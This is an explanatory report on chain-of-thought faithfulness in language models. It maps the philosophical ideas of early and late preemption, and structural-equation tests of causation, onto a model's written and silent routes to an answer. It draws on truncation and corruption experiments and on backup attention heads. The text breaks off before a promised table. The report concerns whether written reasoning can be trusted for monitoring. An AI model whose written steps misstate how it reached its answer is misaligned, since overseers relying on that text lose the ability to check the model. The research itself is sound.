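# Early and late preemption between silent computation and written reasoning in language models

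## What written reasoning is and how it is tested

A large language model is a computer program that continues a piece of text. When asked a question, it can answer at once or write out intermediate steps first. These steps are its written reasoning, which most of the research literature calls chain of thought. Users and developers often take them as a record of how the model reached its answer, and some safety work relies on that, since text is far easier to check than the numbers inside a model. But much of what a model computes never appears in the text. This latent computation takes place in the model's activations, the long lists of numbers it calculates on the way to each word, and it may be enough to produce the answer without help from the written steps.

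Suppose a language model is asked how many pencils are left from 3 boxes of 12 after someone gives 7 away. It might write that 3 × 12 = 36 and that 36 − 7 = 29, and then answer 29. One way to test whether the 29 came from the written 36 is to change the 36 and see whether the answer changes. Researchers have run many experiments of this kind, and what their results mean depends on how a model produces text.

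### From question to answer

Models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In one calculation, called a forward pass, the model takes in the question and everything it has written so far, and computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, adds it to the text and runs another forward pass on the longer text.

Nearly all current language models are transformers, in which a forward pass runs through a fixed stack of layers. Each layer computes new activations for every position in the text, using the activations from the layer below at that position and any earlier ones. When the model is about to write its final "29", it can therefore use the "36" a few tokens back or the "3", "12" and "7" in the question, and nothing in the design favors one source over the other.

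A single pass through the model cannot run a long series of steps in which each needs the result of the one before. He, Fan and colleagues (2026) explain in *Ceiling of a Task* that a longer text lets the model compute more in parallel but not more steps in sequence. Information can go through at most as many steps as there are layers, and the model can add more only by writing a token and feeding it back into the first layer. For this reason, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, describe written reasoning as a form of working memory. A result from a late layer can get back to an early one only through the text, so a long enough chain of dependent steps has to pass through it.

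He and colleagues define the ceiling of a task as the best accuracy that any computation of constant depth can reach on it. They prove that a transformer, however it was trained, cannot exceed this ceiling when its written steps are replaced with material that does not depend on their content. In one of their test tasks, the model must find the combined effect of a long series of rearrangements of five objects, and the ceiling is no better than guessing. Small transformers that wrote out the running result solved this task at every length, but fell to chance once the researchers erased the steps. Nobody knows the ceiling for two collections of competition mathematics, MATH-500 and AIME, but erasing the steps there lowered the accuracy of open models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters by 52 to 82 percentage points.

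The pencil problem is surely nowhere near such limits. Korbak and colleagues distinguish tasks on which a model needs to write out its steps from tasks on which it only tends to, and two operations on small numbers are the second kind for any capable model. Two causal paths lead from the question to the answer, a written route that passes through the content of the written steps and a latent route that does not. On a hard enough problem, only the written route leads to the right answer, but on the pencil problem either would.

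Question-only accuracy, how often a model answers correctly with no written reasoning, gives a rough idea of what a model can do by the latent route. In *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, Ward, Gould, Woodruff and colleagues measured it for 14 models, from GPT-2 (2019) to GPT-5.5 (2026), on 43 sets of tasks. GPT-5.5 succeeded about half the time on questions that take people roughly three minutes. That length has doubled about once a year since 2019, though the 95% interval for the doubling time is wide, from 167 to 691 days. The researchers consider their figures a lower bound, partly because models whose training rewards long reasoning are not used to answering without writing anything first.

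### Faithfulness and plausibility

If both routes can produce the answer, the written steps may not describe the one that did. Written reasoning is faithful, in the causal sense, when it describes the process that produced the answer. This definition comes from earlier work on explaining neural networks in general. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people. The lines about 36 and 29 are highly plausible, and would be equally plausible if the model had computed 29 before writing them.

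Asking people to rate explanations does not test faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that a person who could tell whether an explanation matched the model's inner process would not have needed the explanation. Measuring how useful explanations are to people does not test faithfulness either. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when its output is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Its users would make better decisions because the better-looking explanations would accompany the right outputs, even though the highlighting would have nothing to do with how the system works. They also argue that faithfulness should be treated as a matter of degree, because any explanation simplifies and so will be unfaithful somewhere.

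Faithfulness differs from use. Suppose a model writes out 3 × 12 and then subtracts 7, but its activations carry out the same steps without drawing on the text. The text describes the process correctly but doesn't contribute to it. A model could also use its written steps to store information that no human reader would find there, in which case the steps would contribute to the answer without being faithful. Experiments that alter the text and check whether the answer changes test use directly, but drawing conclusions about faithfulness from them requires a further argument.

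### The truncation test and the corruption test

*Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports the best-known experiments of this sort. The researchers gave eight sets of multiple-choice questions to a 175-billion-parameter model trained to act as a helpful assistant. For each question they collected 100 samples of written reasoning, averaging about four sentences each. After each sample, they asked the model in a new dialogue turn for the single most likely answer.

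In the truncation test, researchers cut off the reasoning after each sentence in turn, starting with no sentences at all, and asked for the answer immediately. They recorded how often it matched the answer the model gave after the full text. In the pencil example, this would mean asking for the answer before any reasoning, and again after "3 × 12 = 36".

The corruption test puts an error into the steps instead. A second model rewrote one sentence to contain a mistake, and the researchers estimated that at least 80% of these rewrites were plausible mistakes. They replaced the original sentence with the altered one and deleted everything after it. The first model then continued the reasoning and gave a final answer, which the researchers compared with its original answer. In their worked example, 30% of a population own a television and 24% of those owners have at least four. The researchers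 changed the 24% to 20%. The model carried the error forward and got 6% instead of its original 7.2%. Since 6% was not among the options, it chose a wrong one, 4.67%.

Lanham and colleagues summarized the results for each set of questions with one score per test. A score of 0 means the answer never changed, wherever the cut or error fell, and higher scores mean it changed more often.

| Questions | Accuracy, question only | Accuracy with written reasoning | Truncation score | Corruption score |
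|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra word problems) | 28% | 43% | 0.44 | 0.52 |
| LogiQA (logic) | 42% | 43% | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 68% | 71% | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| HellaSwag (text completion) | 71% | 66% | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 59% | 63% | 0.11 | 0.20 |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 82% | 84% | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| ARC Challenge (harder school science) | 88% | 90% | 0.05 | 0.11 |
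| ARC Easy (school science) | 96% | 96% | 0.02 | 0.07 |

Written reasoning changed the final answer less than 10% of the time on three science sets and more than 60% of the time on the algebra problems. When further steps no longer changed the answer, Lanham and colleagues took this as a sign of post-hoc reasoning, which a model writes after its conclusion is already certain. If an inserted mistake does change the answer, the model is probably using what it wrote.

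A changed answer is stronger evidence than an unchanged one, because an answer that follows the error must have depended on the altered text somehow. An unchanged answer has more possible explanations. One is that the model could have found the answer without any steps. The table gives some support for this, because the scores fall, with small exceptions, as question-only accuracy rises. Lanham and colleagues suggest the same explanation when they attribute the high algebra score to the model's limited ability to do algebra unaided. Their comparison of model sizes also fits. On seven of the eight sets, a model with 13 billion parameters changed its answer after written reasoning more often than the one with 175 billion, and on plain addition the larger models and the easier sums gave the most unchanged answers. But a model that can answer without its steps may still use them when it has them.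 Lanham and colleagues acknowledge that they had no independent view of the model's internal process to check their interpretation against.

One problem with the truncation test is that a late cut may leave the answer in the text. If the pencil solution is cut after "36 − 7 = 29", the model need only copy the answer. A study by He and colleagues found that the accuracy of truncated reasoning depended on how often the part they kept already stated the answer. Cutting text also removes token positions at which the model could have continued computing silently. This seemed not to matter in 2023, when Lanham and colleagues replaced the reasoning with rows of dots and saw no gain over an immediate answer, but it matters somewhat now. The post *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats* reports that meaningless filler raised the accuracy of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 from 45% to 51%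 on fairly easy competition problems.

Later researchers have refined the corruption test. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, use only questions that the model answered correctly in at least three steps. They alter one step a quarter, half or three quarters of the way through, delete the steps after it and have the model continue in the same turn until it answers. They don't ask for the answer in a separate turn because that can prompt the model to solve the problem again from the question. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, add that removing the steps tests whether the model needs them to produce the answer, while falsifying them tests whether contrary text can override an answer the model has already formed. A model may well change its answer to follow false steps even if it didn't need the original steps to reach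 that answer.

Most published tests, including these two, use open-weight models, whose internal numbers anyone can download and inspect. Jia and Mu used three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, and Cox and colleagues used mainly five models of 1.5 to 9 billion. All are much weaker than the strongest systems of late 2026, which probably affects the results, because models can do more through the latent route as they grow. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Pachocki (2026) and a team at OpenAI found that models that predict ordinary text better also reason better without written steps, and that some changes of architecture also improve this unwritten reasoning. One is the looped transformer, which gets more depth out of a single pass by sending information through the same layers several times before each token. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is reportedly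 of this type, according to draganover (2026) in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*.

### The pencil problem

Suppose an experimenter runs the corruption test on the pencil problem. After the model writes "3 × 12 = 36", the experimenter changes 36 to 37 and lets the model continue. Subtracting 7 from 37 would give 30, but the model still answers 29.

In *Shapley Value Attribution in Chain of Thought*, Gao (2023) had GPT-4 solve school-level word problems in writing, changed a randomly chosen number in each correct solution by up to 3, and made the model continue from there. In 68% of cases, the error did not carry through to the answer. GPT-4 still recovered 65% of the time on problems it got wrong without written steps, so those recoveries did not come from a solution it had already completed in a single pass over the question. Gao mentions two possible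 explanations, the correction of an apparent typo and hidden computation, but leaves the mechanism open.

By Jia and Mu's standard, this kind of recovery means that the written reasoning did not causally determine the output. In the pencil example, the written 36 would then have had no effect, because latent computation produced 29 from the question and would have done so whatever the text contained. But the model may instead have subtracted 7 from the written 36 in the original run, while having a backup method of reaching 29 that it used only when the 36 was changed to 37. Observing the run with 37 therefore does not establish whether the model used the written 36 in the original run.

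Philosophers of causation call the second arrangement preemption. If that is what happened, the written step produced the answer, but the answer would have been 29 even without it.

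## Early and late preemption in the philosophy of causation

Preemption is a problem for the simple idea that a cause is something without which its effect would not have happened. David Hume stated this idea in 1748, but philosophers made little use of it for two centuries because they had no good account of what makes a statement about events that never happened true or false. Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis supplied one around 1970, and Lewis built a theory of causation on it in *Causation* (1973). Much later work on causation tries to repair or replace that theory.

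### Dependence and chains

A counterfactual is a statement about what would have happened if something had gone differently, such as "if she had struck the match, it would have lit". Lewis judges counterfactuals by comparing possible worlds, which are complete ways things could have gone. Under his rule, set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001), the match statement is true if some world where she strikes the match and it lights is more like the actual world than any world where she strikes it and it stays unlit.

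In Lewis's terms, an event e causally depends on an event c if both happened and e would not have happened without c. The two events must be distinct, so that saying "Hello" does not count as a cause of saying "Hello" loudly. Lewis also excludes backtracking, which means reasoning from the absence of an event to a different past. For example, low air pressure causes both a barometer's fall and the storm that follows. It would be backtracking to argue that if the barometer had not fallen, the pressure would have been normal and the storm would not have come. Lewis avoids this by holding the past fixed until just before the event and removing only that event, by a small miracle if necessary. The pressure is then still low, and the storm still comes.

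In this theory, dependence is sufficient for causation but not necessary. Lewis defines a causal chain as a series of actual events, each depending on the one before, and says that c is a cause of e if such a chain leads from c to e. In most cases e depends directly on c and a longer chain adds nothing, but Lewis needed longer chains to account for preemption.

### The two assassins

Two assassins, A and B, agree that one of them will shoot a dictator when he appears in public. Both take aim. A pulls her trigger and her bullet kills him. B sees A pull the trigger and does not fire.

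A's taking aim caused the death and B's did not, but the death depends on neither. B would have fired if A had not taken aim, and A would have fired with or without B. Lewis distinguishes the two by looking for an event between A's taking aim and the death, such as A's bullet being halfway to its target. That event depends on A's taking aim, since the bullet would not otherwise have been in the air. The death in turn depends on that event, because B has given up by then. If the bullet had vanished at that point, the dictator would have lived. Two links of dependence therefore connect A's taking aim to the death.

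Lewis (1986), in the reprint that carries his *Postscripts to "Causation"*, holds that if the intermediate event had been absent, the first cause would still have been there to hold off the backup, but would somehow have failed to produce the intermediate event. The objection that without the bullet in the air A could not have fired, and so B would have, is backtracking, because it reasons from the bullet's absence to a change in what happened earlier.

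No chain leads from B to the death. After taking aim, B watches A and lowers his rifle, and the dictator would still have died if B had not done either of these things.

The intermediate event has to occur after the backup has dropped out. The tightening of A's finger on the trigger comes too early to be the last link, because B is still ready to shoot at that point and would have done so if A had hesitated. In early preemption, the backup drops out before the actual cause has finished producing the effect, and Lewis's method succeeds because the intermediate event can fall in that interval.

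Hitchcock (2001), in *The Intransitivity of Causation Revealed in Equations and Graphs*, finds Lewis's method of tracing chains of dependence contrived. In his example, a trainee assassin shoots while a supervisor stands by in case the trainee loses his nerve. The trainee's shot clearly killed the victim, but few people would establish this by imagining a bullet that disappears in mid-flight. Some obvious chains of dependence also do not look like causation. A boulder rolls toward a hiker, who sees it, ducks and survives. He would not have ducked if the boulder had not fallen, and he would not have survived if he had not ducked. By Lewis's definition, the falling boulder caused him to survive.

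Lewis accepts such results. In *Causation as Influence* (Lewis, 2000), he discusses a contest in which Black makes a move, Red answers it, and the answer wins Red the contest. He concludes that Black's move caused Red's victory, and that people resist this conclusion partly because moves like Black's generally help Black. He adds that historians trace causes through chains in the same way. Hitchcock replies that if some other method can pick out the right assassin, we need not accept the odd verdict about the hiker.

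### Suzy and Billy

Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle. Suzy's rock gets there first and shatters it. A moment later, Billy's rock flies through the place where the bottle stood. Without Suzy's throw, Billy's rock would have shattered the bottle.

Suzy's throw caused the shattering, but the chain of dependence that worked for the assassins fails here. Suzy's rock being in mid-flight depends on her throw, but the shattering doesn't depend on her rock being there. If it had vanished halfway, Billy's rock, which was also in the air, would have shattered the bottle. Collins, in *Counterfactuals, Causation, and Preemption*, points out that the same is true of every position of Suzy's rock before the impact, because until then nothing has happened to stop Billy's rock.

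This is late preemption, because the backup is still under way when the effect occurs, and the effect stops it. No time passes between the end of the backup and the shattering, so there is no intermediate event then for the shattering to depend on.

Late preemption does not require the two processes to be nearly simultaneous. Hitchcock (2007), in *Prevention, Preemption, and the Principle of Sufficient Reason*, describes a victim who drinks coffee at noon. The coffee contains two poisons, one that kills within an hour and one that takes between one and two hours. The fast poison kills him by one o'clock. The slow poison was also in his body and would have killed him by two if the fast one had not killed him first.

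For Lewis, Billy's process is missing one step, the impact of his rock on an intact bottle. If no step were missing, late preemption would be hard to distinguish from a case in which both rocks break the bottle. Bernstein's *David Lewis' Theories of Causation and their Influence* instead describes Billy's process as running to the end, since his rock completed its flight.

### Overdetermination and trumping

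If the two rocks hit the bottle at the same instant, each hard enough to shatter it, this is symmetric overdetermination. Both causes run to completion and neither cuts off the other. Lewis set these cases aside as poor tests of a theory because it is unclear whether each throw is a cause or only the two together are. He thought it clear only that if one throw is a cause, the other is too. Hitchcock reports that most people count each as a cause.

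Lewis long believed that preemption always works by interrupting a backup process. Jonathan Schaffer changed his mind with cases he called trumping. In one, a sergeant and a major shout "Advance!" at the same moment, and the soldiers, who obey the higher rank, advance because of the major's order, although the sergeant's alone would have had the same result. The major's voice may block the sergeant's somewhere in each soldier's brain, but the major's order would be the cause even if it did not. In another case, under the laws of magic, the first spell cast in a day takes effect at midnight. Merlin casts a spell to turn a prince into a frog, and Morgana casts the same spell later that day. Merlin's spell is the cause, and because no process runs between a spell and its effect at midnight, there is none to interrupt.

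Lewis then renamed the two original kinds early cutting and late cutting, so that "preemption" could cover trumping as well. Hitchcock instead treats trumping as a form of overdetermination, and Bernstein describes it as still in dispute whether trumping is a kind of preemption.

### Lewis's attempts at a repair

Most philosophers have concluded from these cases that causation cannot simply be counterfactual dependence. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Northcott (2021) holds that we can still equate the two despite preemption. Anyone who equates them must either find some way in which the shattering depends on Suzy's throw or deny that her throw caused it.

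An obvious way to find such a dependence is to describe the effect more exactly. Without Suzy's throw, Billy's rock would have shattered the bottle a moment later. Philosophers call an event fragile if it could not have happened at any other time or in any other manner. If the shattering was fragile, Billy's rock would have produced a different shattering, and the one that actually occurred depended on Suzy's throw.

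Lewis gave two reasons for rejecting the view that events are fragile. First, people do not usually think of events that way. In the longer *Causation as Influence* (Lewis, 2004), he mentions that he once moved a seminar talk from October to December instead of canceling it, because he wanted that very event to take place. Second, fragile events would have too many causes. Suppose a poison works more slowly on a full stomach. If the victim's death was fragile, it depended on his dinner, so the dinner was a cause of death. Billy's rock would also be a cause of the bottle's breaking, because its slight gravitational pull on Suzy's rock affects exactly how the bottle breaks.

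L. A. Paul proposed keeping the ordinary standard for what counts as the same event and asking whether, without the cause, the effect would have happened later or not at all. Suzy's throw passes this test because it made the bottle shatter sooner, but Billy's throw fails it. Lewis saw no good reason to count events that hasten an effect as causes but not events that delay it. If delaying events count too, the dinner is again a cause of the death because it delayed it.

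In 1986, Lewis had tried a different approach, which he called quasi-dependence. If Suzy threw the same rock in the same way, under the same laws, but Billy were absent, the shattering would depend on her throw in the ordinary sense, so the process from throw to shattering would be causal. The process in the original case is the same in itself and differs only in its surroundings. If a process's intrinsic character and the laws determine whether it is causal, then the original process must be causal too. The same argument doesn't apply to Billy's throw, because his rock never struck an intact bottle.

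By 2000 Lewis considered quasi-dependence a bad idea, partly because of trumping. The sergeant's order reaches the soldiers and they advance, just as they would if he had shouted alone. In that case the advance would depend on his order, so by the rule of quasi-dependence his order would also be a cause in the original case.

Another reason was that some causation depends on the surroundings. In an example from the philosopher Ned Hall, a fighter pilot shoots down an interceptor that was about to attack a bomber, and the bomber then hits its target. The bombing depends on the pilot's action. But if the interceptor had been about to receive an order to return to base, the bombing would not have depended on the pilot's action, even though that action and the bomber's flight would have been the same. Comparing a process with its duplicate therefore cannot always settle whether one event caused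 another.

Lewis's last proposal analyzed causation in terms of influence. An alteration of an event is a version of it, or a close substitute, that differs slightly in time or manner. One event influences another if a substantial range of alterations of the first, none too distant from what actually happened, would have led to differing alterations of the second. This test considers when and how the effect would have occurred, as well as whether it would have occurred. If Suzy had thrown a heavier rock, or aimed at the neck of the bottle, the bottle would have broken differently. The same changes to Billy's throw would have made almost no difference. Likewise, the soldiers would have taken cover if the major had ordered it, but not if only the sergeant had.

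Influence comes in degrees, so Lewis could say that Suzy's throw is much more of a cause than Billy's, even if Billy's has some tiny effect. But the definition relies on a judgment about which alterations are too distant. If Billy had thrown early enough, his rock would have arrived first and changed the shattering a great deal. The definition also still counts too many things as causes. In an example from Jonathan Bennett, rain in December delays a forest fire from January to February. The rain influences the fire, but few people would say it caused the fire.

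Collins describes cases with the opposite problem. If Merlin knows only the prince-to-frog spell and can cast it only at noon, there are no alterations of his spell to consider, yet it still turns the prince into a frog. The same problem arises with any backup that would have produced the effect exactly when and how the actual cause did.

A case that Lewis took from Harry Frankfurt shows why he kept chains in the new theory. A neuroscientist wants Jones to behave in a certain way and can read his brain. If she saw that he was about to do something else, she would take control and make him do what she wants. He does it on his own, so she never interferes. Jones's initial brain state causes his behavior but does not influence it in Lewis's sense, because the neuroscientist would have corrected for any alteration to that state. The two are connected only through a chain of two steps. The initial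 state influences a later stage, in which she has read his brain and decided to leave him alone, and that stage influences what he does. This is a case of early preemption, with the neuroscientist as the backup.

### Structural equations and freezing

Since about 2000, many philosophers have used causal models, which economists and other scientists developed. A causal model describes a situation with variables and equations that determine their values. Hitchcock and the computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl adapted the method to questions about what caused a particular event. For Suzy and Billy, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses five variables, each of which is 1 if its event happens and 0 if it does not.

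- ST: Suzy throws.
- BT: Billy throws.
- SH: Suzy's rock hits the bottle.
- BH: Billy's rock hits the bottle.
- BS: the bottle shatters.

The equations are:

- ST = 1
- BT = 1
- SH = ST
- BH = BT and not SH
- BS = SH or BH

The first two equations record that both children throw. Each of the others stands for a set of counterfactuals. According to the fourth, Billy's rock hits the bottle if and only if he throws and Suzy's rock does not hit it. The variables on the right of an equation determine the one on the left, so the two sides are not interchangeable. To find out what would have happened if a variable had been different, one replaces its equation with the new value, keeps the other equations and solves for the remaining variables. Like Lewis's small miracle, the new value changes what comes after it but not what came before.

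Suppose Suzy does not throw, so ST = 0 and therefore SH = 0. Since Billy throws and Suzy's rock does not hit, BH = 1 and therefore BS = 1. The bottle still shatters, so the model gives the same negative result as the simple test of dependence.

The remedy is to freeze one variable at its actual value while changing another. Billy's rock did not hit the bottle, so we freeze BH at 0. If we then set ST to 0, neither rock hits and the bottle stays whole, so the shattering depends on Suzy's throw with BH frozen. When we test Billy's throw in the same way, freezing SH at its actual value of 1 and setting BT to 0, the bottle still shatters.

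| Change to the model | SH | BH | BS |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Suzy does not throw | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Suzy does not throw, BH frozen at 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Billy does not throw, SH frozen at 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Hitchcock turns this test into a definition. A route from one variable to another is a series of variables, each of which appears on the right-hand side of the equation for the next. The route is active if the last variable depends on the first when all variables off the route are held at their actual values. One event is a cause of another if an active route connects them.

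Suzy's throw affects the shattering by two routes. One goes directly through the impact of her rock, and the other goes through Billy's rock, which hers keeps from hitting the bottle. If Suzy doesn't throw, Billy's rock hits the bottle and shatters it anyway. Freezing BH, so that Billy's rock still doesn't hit, blocks the second route and allows the direct route to be tested by itself.

Early preemption can be handled in the same way, with simpler equations. In the case of the two assassins, let A be 1 if the first assassin fires, B be 1 if the second fires, and D be 1 if the dictator dies. Then A = 1, B = not A, and D = A or B. With B held at 0, D depends on A. Hitchcock can therefore recognize the first assassin's shot as the cause without imagining that the bullet vanishes in mid-flight or accepting that causation always carries through a chain. In the case of the boulder and the hiker,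 he finds no active route from the boulder to the hiker's survival.

Halpern later gave a definition that also uses only actual values for the frozen variables. Dyrkolbotn (2017), in *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality*, states it in three conditions. First, the effect must actually have occurred. Second, there must be a way to prevent the effect by changing the candidate cause while holding some set of other variables at their actual values. Third, no smaller part of the candidate, which can consist of several variables, may meet these conditions by itself. If both rocks hit the bottle at once, removing one throw makes no difference even with the other rock's impact frozen, so under this definition the cause is the two throws together.

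Hitchcock wanted each throw to count as a separate cause in such cases, so he allowed variables off the route to take values they did not actually have, provided that this changed nothing on the route. Suzy's throw then counts because the bottle's shattering would have depended on it if Billy had not thrown. But this relaxed rule also counts some events as causes when they are not. In an example from Eric Hiddleston, a bodyguard puts an antidote into coffee that nobody has poisoned. The drinker's survival would have depended on the antidote if the coffee had been poisoned, so the rule implies that the bodyguard caused him to survive, even though he was never in danger.

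### What to freeze and what to include

Freezing requires a stranger supposition in late preemption than in early preemption. For the assassins, we suppose that A did not fire and that B still did not fire, which is easy to imagine. For the rocks, we suppose that Suzy did not throw and that Billy's rock still did not hit the bottle. But Billy has thrown, his aim is good and the bottle is standing there, so, as Collins notes, Billy's rock would have to miss by a miracle. Collins thinks the equations make this difficulty less visible without removing it.

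Hitchcock raises a related objection about the two poisons. The freezing test needs a variable for the bodily processes by which the slow poison kills. These processes did not occur, so their variable is frozen at 0. But they might fail to occur because the victim is healthy or because he is already dead, and in the actual case he was dead. So it is not obvious that he would have been alive at two o'clock if he had not taken the fast poison and the processes had still not occurred. Hitchcock also doubts that people think about unknown bodily processes when they judge which poison was responsible.

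The active-route test can also count an action as a cause when many people would not. An assistant bodyguard who wants a promotion puts an antidote in the victim's coffee. His friend then adds poison so that the assistant will appear to have foiled a murder. The friend would not have added the poison without the antidote. If the poison is held fixed, the victim's survival depends on the antidote. But there would have been no poison if the assistant had not acted, and many people deny that he caused the victim to survive. Hitchcock reports that opinions differ, and takes this as a sign that there may be no single concept behind all causal judgments.

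The most general difficulty is that the verdict depends on which variables the model includes. If a model of Suzy and Billy contains only ST (Suzy throws) and BS (the bottle shatters), the bottle shatters whether or not Suzy throws, and there is no other variable to hold fixed, so her throw does not count as a cause. Adding BT (Billy throws) is not enough, because the resulting equation, BS = ST or BT, would be the same if both rocks had hit at once. A model can represent late preemption only if it has separate variables for the two impacts.

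Halpern and Hitchcock have proposed that adding variables to a good model should not overturn its verdict. This excludes the model with only ST and BS. Hitchcock has also suggested that a model should contain enough variables to capture the essential structure of the situation. But if that structure is causal, choosing the model requires already knowing a good deal about the causes, so the requirement is circular for anyone who hopes to define causation this way. It is less of a problem for those who only want to draw conclusions from causal knowledge they already have. Hitchcock calls finding an appropriate model "more a matter of art than science".

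Even with the same variables and equations, whether something counts as a cause can depend on which values a variable is allowed to take. Dyrkolbotn imagines that Jane gives Bob half a lethal dose of poison and Julie gives him a full one. If Julie could have given him only half a dose or a full one, both women would have had to act differently for Bob to live, and by Halpern's definition each is part of the cause. If Julie could also have given him nothing, a change in her action alone would have saved him, so Jane is not part of the cause, even though both women acted as before.

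The discussion so far assumes that causes determine their effects. Preemption also causes trouble for accounts that allow for chance and say that a cause makes its effect more likely. If neither child's aim is perfect, Billy's throw raises the chance that the bottle will shatter, even when Suzy's rock gets there first and his contributes nothing. Lewis describes a switch that turns off a reliable system and turns on an unreliable one meant to produce the same effect. Someone throws the switch, and by luck the unreliable system works. Throwing the switch caused the effect, although it made the effect less likely than leaving the reliable system running would have.

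## Applying preemption to a language model's two routes to an answer

Researchers often disable one part of a neural network and check whether the output changes to find out which parts produce it. This simple test of counterfactual dependence can fail in a network for the same reason it fails for Suzy's throw. Mueller (2024) made this argument in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* and brought the idea of preemption into the study of neural networks.

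### Backups inside neural networks

Researchers ablate, or disable, a part of a model by overwriting its activation with zero, its average over many texts, or its value on a different input. If the output changes, they count the part as a cause. Mueller imagines two neurons, either of which can bring a third close to its maximum. Overwriting only one of them hardly affects the third, so a researcher who tests them one at a time will wrongly conclude that neither contributes.

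Mueller considers such redundancy common, since networks often work almost as well after engineers remove many of their parts. Mueller also warns that some kinds of processing may be more redundant than others, in which case the quick test would keep missing causes in the same kinds of processing.

The two neurons in this example act at the same time, so this is a case of symmetric overdetermination. In preemption, as Mueller describes it, the first neuron also triggers something that cancels the effect of the second, and the second takes over if the first is missing. Mueller gives backup attention heads and the Hydra effect as examples from real models.

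An attention head is a unit that carries information from earlier positions in a text to the current one. When GPT-2 small, a 2019 model, completes "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", three heads known as name movers help supply "Mary". In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) disabled all three. The gap between the model's scores for the right and wrong names fell only from 2.57 points to 2.29, because eight backup heads roughly tripled their contribution. McGrath and colleagues (2023) reported a similar compensation between whole layers, called the Hydra effect, in the model Chinchilla 7B.

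Ablating one part at a time finds the preempting cause only if the backup is imperfect. In strict preemption, the backup makes up for the whole loss, so disabling the actual cause changes nothing and the test misses both, not only the backup as Mueller says. A test of the three name movers can detect them only by the 0.28 points that the backups fail to replace. Gong and colleagues also prove that a completely dormant backup can be indistinguishable from an irrelevant part while the main part is working, since disabling either leaves the output unchanged.

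Gong and colleagues then ran what amounts to a freezing test. They disabled the name movers and held the eight backup heads at their outputs from the intact model. The right name's lead shrank by a further 0.57 points, so the backup heads had been making up for part of the loss. But the right name still led by about 1.7 points, so other parts of the model favored it too. Unlike the second assassin, who never fires, the backup heads had contributed a little even in the intact model, and they contributed more once the name movers were disabled.

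Mueller argues that preemption is still a problem when the parts of a network contribute by degrees, rather than either happening or not as events do, because a redundant part still shows only a small effect when tested alone. Researchers also tend to keep only the parts whose effects exceed a cutoff, which turns the degrees back into yes or no. The difference matters even less for written reasoning, where the effect of interest is usually a definite answer such as 29.

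Mueller concedes that nobody had yet shown simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. When several parts of a model promote the same output, their effects usually add up, so removing any one of them measurably lowers that output's score. But an answer's score can drop without the answer changing, and most tests of written reasoning record only the answer.

### Whether the backup was inactive

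Compensation after an ablation does not prove that the model had a backup. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that the compensation often comes from a part of the model that was already working against the output and now does so less. They asked four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters whether simple factual statements were true. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for more than half of the preference for the right verdict. They changed this signal in steps, from its normal value to the value it has for the opposite statement, rather than simply deleting it.

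Ahmad and colleagues found that later components responded in roughly straight lines as the main signal weakened. A backup that switches on when the main signal fails should instead stay at its resting level for a while and then rise. Of 81 later components that the main neurons could influence, 68 responded reliably, and 52 of those moved in the opposite direction to the main signal. Some of them pushed against the right verdict in the undisturbed model, and pushed less as the main signal weakened. Seven of the ten heads that the researchers could test in GPT-2 small's name circuit followed the same kind of line.

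If this account is right, a car with its brake on is a better comparison than the two assassins. If the driver eases the brake as the engine loses power, the car can keep its speed without a second engine. However, the experiments covered only true-or-false verdicts and the name circuit, and *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) found a mixture of mechanisms in GPT-2 XL. Disabling ten heads set off compensation of 0.97 points. Other heads and layers contributed 0.51 points by increasing their support for the output, and the rest came from weaker suppression and from the rescaling of activations before the output.

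The two explanations differ over what was happening before anyone intervened, which is also the open question about the pencil problem.

### From network parts to written reasoning

Nobody appears to have applied early or late preemption to written reasoning by name. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling Language Skills via Path-Level Circuit Discovery*, apply Mueller's warning about preemption to paths between the components of GPT-2. Their example, in which Suzy and Billy throw at the same moment, illustrates a different problem. Vervoort and Nikolaev (2025), in *Causes in neuron diagrams, and testing causal reasoning in Large Language Models*, give chatbots a puzzle involving early preemption and ask them to name the cause. They do not ask whether a chatbot's own reasoning has that structure.

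In the mapping that follows, the freezing test and the general form of the equations come from Hitchcock, Halpern and Pearl, and the idea that networks contain preemption comes from Mueller. The choice of variables for the written and latent routes, and the conclusions about them, are original to this report.

Three variables describe what the model does on the pencil problem.

- W is 1 if the model has sound written steps to work from, and 0 if the steps are missing or an experimenter has spoiled them.
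- K is 1 if the model can solve the problem silently, and 0 if it cannot.
- A is 1 if the model gives the right answer, 29, and 0 if it gives any other.

In an ordinary run of a capable model, all three are 1. Suppose first that the written route produces the answer. The model takes the 36 from its own text and subtracts 7, and silent computation would supply the 29 only if the text did not. Let B be 1 if this silent backup supplies the answer. The equations are:

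- B = K and not W
- A = W or B

This case has the same structure as the story of the two assassins. The written steps correspond to the shot that kills, and B corresponds to the shot that never comes.

Now suppose that the latent route produces the answer. The model gets 29 from the question alone, and the lines it goes on to write contribute nothing, although they would have led a less capable model to 29. Let C be 1 if silent computation supplies the answer, and R be 1 if the written steps supply it. The equations are:

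- C = K
- R = W and not C
- A = C or R

The table gives the result for every setting of W and K.

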